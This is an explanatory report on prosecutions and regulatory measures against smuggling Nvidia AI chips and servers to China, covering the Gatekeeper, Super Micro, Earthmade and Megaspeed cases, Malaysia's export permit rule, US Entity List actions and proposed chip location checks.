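The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in Texas on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

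Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four American cases, including this one, as sharing a route through Southeast Asia. Gatekeeper fits that description only in part. The Wire China used court documents to trace the shipments:

- In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that connect up to eight GPUs each, from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. A courier took them from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The buyer was a company in Shenzhen.
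- In February 2025 Hsu tried to export part of a second order through Atlanta, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents stopped it.
- The group then moved chips through warehouses around New York, where workers disguised their origin. Investigators say that the group exported these shipments to Canada, and that they probably went on to China from there.

The first lot therefore passed through Southeast Asia, which was only a false destination for the second. The payments went through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia, as well as China and Taiwan. The later shipments seem to have bypassed Southeast Asia.

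The $160 million is also more than the value of the chips that got through. According to The Wire China, it is the approximate price of the 7,000 or more GPUs that Hsu initially agreed to buy. US authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The first lot contained at most 480 GPUs, at eight to a baseboard.

Hsu told Lenovo that the first lot was for an end user in the United States. That statement resembles those in Singapore's Aperia charges, but Texas prosecutors did not need to charge fraud against Lenovo. Lenovo told The Wire China that the deal was a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified their identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

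Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen living in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods, and Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen born in China, with conspiring to violate ECRA. Gong allegedly directed the warehouse work. Yuan ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company and allegedly agreed to tell inspectors not to say that the goods were going to China.

The case against Yuan also rests on an undercover operation. In May 2025, BIS agents secretly removed GPUs from a New Jersey warehouse, and the smugglers apparently believed thieves had taken them. Someone linked to the Hong Kong buyer offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Yuan allegedly organised a team to inspect the chips before the buyer's side paid. The money went into a government-controlled account, and agents detained the goods again when three trucks came to collect them.

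### The Super Micro indictment

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Liaw is a US citizen and the other two are citizens of Taiwan, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Super Micro is not a defendant.

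The alleged scheme depended on a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors have not named. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed its executives to order servers from Super Micro, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The servers were usually assembled in the United States. They then went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to the Southeast Asian company, according to CFO Dive, before allegedly ending up in China.

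Dennis gives $2.5 billion as the value of the servers sold to the Southeast Asian company. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of them went on to China, which is still more than three times the Gatekeeper total. News reports often use the larger figure and call this a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme.

The three defendants originally faced one count each of conspiring to violate ECRA, conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the US government. eWeek lists maximum terms of 20, five and five years, respectively. For the same kind of smuggling conspiracy charge against Gong in Texas, the Justice Department listed a maximum of 10 years.

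In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer carried out an end-use check, an official visit to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), Sun allegedly helped to stage dummy servers and made false statements to the officer, although the real servers had already gone to China. If a co-founder and a sales manager arranged the orders, the manufacturer's own checks on its customer were probably of little use. Super Micro has said that the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls, and in August it added that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

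In a similar case on 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors allege that Lui smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China. *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China* (Popa, 2026) gives the route as Malaysia and Singapore. An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold to the Chinese government, according to *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Such sales would relate to the military and surveillance concerns behind the export controls.

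### Pleas and sentences by December 2026

The known convictions all come from guilty pleas.

| Case | Defendant | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALX Solutions | Geng and Yang | Probably one guilty plea and a sentence of a year and a day; the other defendant's position is unclear |
| Janford Realtor | Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | Charged; no known plea, verdict or sentence |
| Gatekeeper | Hsu and Hao Global | Pleaded guilty; no known sentence |
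| Gatekeeper | Gong and Yuan | Pleaded not guilty; no known verdict |
| Super Micro | Sun | Pleaded guilty; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Super Micro | Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; trial reportedly due in March 2027 |
| Super Micro | Chang | Had not appeared in court as of October |
| Earthmade | Lui | Arrested and charged; no known verdict |

The ALX entry is an inference from two reports. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reported that a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles on 16 January 2026 to a conspiracy to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reported that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national on 12 June to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The nationality, the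 goods and the prosecutors' district match the ALX case, but either report may concern someone other than Geng or Yang, and the two may concern different people. If the match is right, the sentence was far below the 20-year maximum for the original charge. The extra day probably helps the defendant, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only on sentences of more than a year.

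Hsu could receive up to 10 years for smuggling and five for the export charge. Five years is much lower than ECRA's maximum of 20, so Hsu seems to have pleaded guilty to a lesser export offence. Covering Katy News reported that Hsu had agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten the sentence, and that sentencing was set for 18 February 2026. Courts often postpone sentencing until a cooperating defendant has testified, and may have done so here, since Gong and Yuan were still awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026.

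In the Super Micro case, Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026. Liaw was released on a $5 million bond, with trial set for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. On 8 October, Sun pleaded guilty to the three original conspiracy counts and a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

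*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has since moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. That report is the only source for the new date. If the date is correct, the court will sentence Sun about six months after Liaw's trial begins, which would leave time for Sun to testify. Neither side has said that Sun will. Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt, and prosecutors would still have to prove that Liaw knew the servers were going to China.

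## Malaysia's export permit and the Megaspeed investigations

Several of the alleged routes to China ran through Malaysia, which had no permit requirement aimed at AI chips until July 2025. On 14 July, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that all exports, transshipments and transits of such chips would require a strategic trade permit, effective immediately.

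### The permit rule

The legal basis is section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The act controls goods that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, mainly through a list of named items. Section 12 is a catch-all for unlisted goods. Anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that such goods are for a "restricted activity" must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them. Restricted activities include supporting the development, production, use or spread of these weapons or their delivery systems, and dealing with people engaged in such work.

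MITI applied section 12 to AI chips through its *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), which it updated that December. The directive covers powerful chips, the computers and assemblies that contain them, and some information security equipment. Its drafters largely copied the technical limits from US export rules, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's commentary *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. The directive exempts less powerful chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, but this exception does not cover A100s, H100s or H200s. It applies to chips from any country, although the press statement mentions only American ones.

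An exporter emails an assessment form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat, which decides whether the shipment needs a permit. According to Baker McKenzie, a permit application must include a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. An exporter therefore needs American permission to get a Malaysian permit for a shipment to China.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) gives the maximum penalties for failing to notify:

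| Offender | Intentional or knowing | Unintentional or unknowing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | RM10 million, 10 years in prison, or both | RM5 million, 5 years in prison, or both |
| Company | RM20 million | RM10 million |

A fine of RM20 million is about US$4.8 million, the price of twelve eight-GPU H100 servers at $400,000 each. A company moving hundreds of servers might treat that as a cost of business, so the prison terms for individuals are probably the stronger deterrent.

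A more basic weakness of the rule is that its documents are inconsistent about when it applies. The press statement refers to all exports of high-performance American chips. Under the directive and the act, an exporter has to give notice only when there is reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* tells companies to submit the form for any product that meets or might meet the technical limits. Rahmat Lim & Partners concluded that, on a plain reading of the law, an exporter with no suspicion of a weapons link need not give notice, but the firm was unsure whether the ministry would insist on it anyway.

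In November 2026 the ministry was still describing the permit as compulsory for every such shipment. But someone who had sent H100s to a Chinese shopping company could argue in court that nobody had reason to suspect a weapons programme. Prosecutors might reply that the US government cites the chips' use in weapons design as one reason for its controls, so anyone in the trade has grounds for suspicion. Which argument would succeed is unclear, though courts usually give a statute more weight than a press statement.

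### What the permit can miss

The permit applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that importing chips requires no licence and that data centres do not have to disclose their end users. The ministry therefore has no licensing record of the chips in the country to check departures against. It would have to compare customs declarations for imports and exports, or visit the data centres and count the chips.

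The permit also does not affect rental, because nothing leaves the country when a Chinese company uses a server in Johor over the internet. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia, as a supplier, requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, but a company that is not a partner may never have agreed to these conditions.

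Smugglers who mislabel shipments are also unlikely to email the ministry a form 30 days ahead. The permit may be more useful after the chips have left, because investigators who find that a company exported H100s without notice may be able to charge it for that alone, without first finding out who received them. The ministry noted in November 2026 that giving customs false information about the chips is a separate offence under the Customs Act 1967.

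Malaysia's permit rule came after most of the shipments in the 2025 prosecutions. The Florida defendants allegedly completed their exports by January 2025, and Singapore's charges over the Aperia companies concern statements and sales up to February. The rule would not normally make earlier shipments criminal, so Malaysian prosecutors would have to rely on customs law or on older parts of the Strategic Trade Act.

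Enforcement seems to have been at an early stage sixteen months after the rule began. On 13 November 2026 the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia had been re-exported and, if so, whether lawfully. The ministry presumably lacked a complete set of permits and matching customs records, which would have answered both questions.

The US licence requirement of November 2026 partly closes the import gap, because sellers will have to give US officials an application naming the buyer. It does not help locate chips that had already been imported.

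### Megaspeed and its Malaysian arm

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is a tenant in Malaysian data centres and brings in its own servers and AI chips, according to the ministry's statement, reported by Tan (2026) in *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed*. A lawful rental business would operate this way, but a smuggler could use the same arrangement as cover because it provides an innocent reason for importing many GPUs.

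The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In February 2025, the month of the Aperia raids, Singapore's police and customs opened an inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed. Malaysian police started an inquiry into the transit of chips in April, though it is not clear that Megaspeed was its subject.

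In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. Nvidia may have found something wrong, or it may only have wanted to avoid supplying a company under investigation. Nvidia later said it had located nearly all of the chips, which is evidence against large-scale diversion, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

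On 24 June 2025 US officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed. In the American account, BIS acted together with Singapore's law enforcement, and the joint statement calls the check an "enforcement action". But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a voluntary check by BIS and says Singapore learned only then of the American interest in the company. If so, the two countries had been investigating Megaspeed separately for about four months.

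Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, on the same day and impounded her passport because she did not live in Singapore. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that there was not enough evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from returning to Singapore.

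This finding covers Huang, not the company. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began, so even with enough evidence, police may have trouble bringing anyone to court.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said that its business was lawful and complied with US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). It has also said that Huang left in August 2025 and that it has opened an internal investigation.

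### The dispute over evidence

The Megaspeed inquiry depends far more on foreign records than the Aperia case does, because in the Aperia case sales within Singapore may be enough to prove a statement false. In the Megaspeed inquiry, police were trying to find out whether servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations. Those declarations are in Singapore, but any evidence contradicting them is in Malaysia or beyond.

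Police also wanted information from Super Micro, but the Ministry of Home Affairs says the company gave limited cooperation. Singapore's police and prosecutors asked the US authorities for help on 7 July 2025, and from September the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. Singapore had received little in response by 12 November 2026, when the ministry published its account.

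The American joint statement came five days later and did not address the complaint. Its stated purpose was to correct inaccurate public reporting, and it set out the US timeline. The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation of Megaspeed. The two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and cited their record of 17 defendants charged in six semiconductor investigations.

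US authorities may have stayed silent because they were already investigating people at Super Micro when Singapore asked for the company's records. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder and two others over a separate alleged scheme, and prosecutors are often reluctant to share evidence that might alert a suspect. Neither government has given this explanation, and it would not account for the lack of help after the charges became public.

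Malaysian officials made four statements within about five days, after Megaspeed had become front-page news.

| November 2026 | Speaker | Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Johari Ghani, trade minister | Speedmatrix was not under investigation; there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request |
| 13 | Trade ministry | It had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and its data-centre visits were routine |
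| 13 | Anwar Ibrahim, prime minister | Nothing indicated that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia; neither Singapore nor the US had made a formal request |
| 14 or 15 | Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, home minister | Police had been investigating since April 2025; the US had complained through the trade ministry |

AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) reports Saifuddin's remarks on the police inquiry, which falls under the Strategic Trade Act and concerns American allegations that Malaysia was a transit point for diverted chips. The trade ministry leads the wider investigation, which includes the central bank, the tax authority and customs, and the police update the ministry on their inquiry. Saifuddin did not say whether the police had found anything.

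The statements can all be literally true. Police could be examining the general allegation without treating Speedmatrix as a suspect, and a complaint is not necessarily a formal request for evidence. But the statements are still in tension. The trade minister announced that Speedmatrix was not under investigation while his own ministry was leading an inquiry into the kind of trade that Speedmatrix's parent was suspected of. Three days later, the ministry warned people not to take its visits as clearance.

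Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information. In November 2026 his ministry wrote that Singapore had sought information from "the US and other destination jurisdictions", without naming Malaysia, where the servers had gone. Anwar's denial may apply only to a "formal" request, which could mean one made under a legal assistance treaty rather than a call from one police force to another. Or Singapore's 2025 request may have concerned Aperia's servers and not Megaspeed's. One of the governments would have to publish the request or describe it more exactly to settle the point.

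Malaysia also has much to lose if an inquiry finds wrongdoing. Data centres made up 43.9% of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, according to Teoh. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new data centres had stalled while they waited for Washington.

### The Entity List rule

On 23 November 2026, without waiting for a criminal case, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, the US list of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American-controlled goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk" that the firms are helping to divert advanced chips and computers or will do so later. A committee of officials from several departments made the decision and was not legally required to hear from the companies first.

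The rule contains no finding that a diversion took place and does not identify any chips that reached an unauthorised user. A company can therefore be on the list without having done anything unlawful. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne goes further than the rule or the joint statement, describing Megaspeed as a firm that US authorities allege has diverted chips to China.

The listed firms are:

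- in Singapore, Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions
- in Malaysia, Speedmatrix and MSFusion
- in Thailand, Megaspeed (Thailand)
- PT Megaspeed International, which Bot Mutiny places in Malaysia

The last entry is probably Indonesian. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, and Malaysia's trade ministry counts only two of the seven as Malaysian, according to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026). News reports describe Apex as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and has said it will pursue all legal avenues.

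The listing may change little for new AI chips, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed and sales to Singapore and Malaysia had needed a licence since 19 November. But it covers every item subject to US export rules, which could include spare parts and software for servers that Megaspeed already has. BIS will also review any licence application with a presumption of denial.

The day after BIS filed the rule listing the seven firms, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve them, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). This could hurt a company that keeps its servers in rented space more than losing access to new chips. It could also make the chips harder to trace. If an operator evicts Speedmatrix, the servers will have to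 be moved, and officials would need to record them before they left.

### A US-Singapore mechanism

On 24 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced that Singapore was working with the United States on a mechanism, not yet in place, to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). He said at the same press conference that Singapore's own inquiry was about whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore law.

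This is a change of emphasis for Singapore. Twelve days earlier, its government had repeated that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. The two positions are compatible if the mechanism is only for sharing information. Singapore could tell BIS about suspicious orders and shipments, and the US could help Singapore obtain suppliers' records, without Singapore law requiring a US licence. If Singapore also stopped shipments because they lacked a US licence, it would have to explain why it was enforcing a foreign rule it had not agreed to.

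In the Megaspeed case, Singapore might have learned of the US investigation through the mechanism before June 2025, and a deadline for answering requests might have produced the Super Micro records. The mechanism would probably not have shown where the servers went after Malaysia unless Malaysia had also joined.

### Checking a chip's location

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, takes a different approach by requiring a way to verify where exported chips are. One method is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which answers with a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken by the reply limits how far away the chip can be:

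maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which is too close for it to be in mainland China. A smuggler cannot speed up the answer, and delaying it only makes the chip seem farther away. The empty machines allegedly used to deceive an inspector in the Super Micro case would fail this test because they could not produce the right key.

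The method is better at showing that a chip is in the right place than that it was smuggled. A chip that does not respond may be in Shenzhen, or it may be switched off, broken or on a network without internet access. Investigators would still have to follow up, but they would know which servers to ask about. Chips already sold might need new software, which a smuggler has no reason to install. Confirming a chip's location also does not show who is renting it.

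Besides cost and complexity, security is a possible objection. In August 2025 Nvidia opposed building remote controls into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. That objection is strong against a switch that disables a chip but weaker against a check that only reports its location, though such a check could still expose information that a customer wants to keep private. The bill remained a proposal in December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
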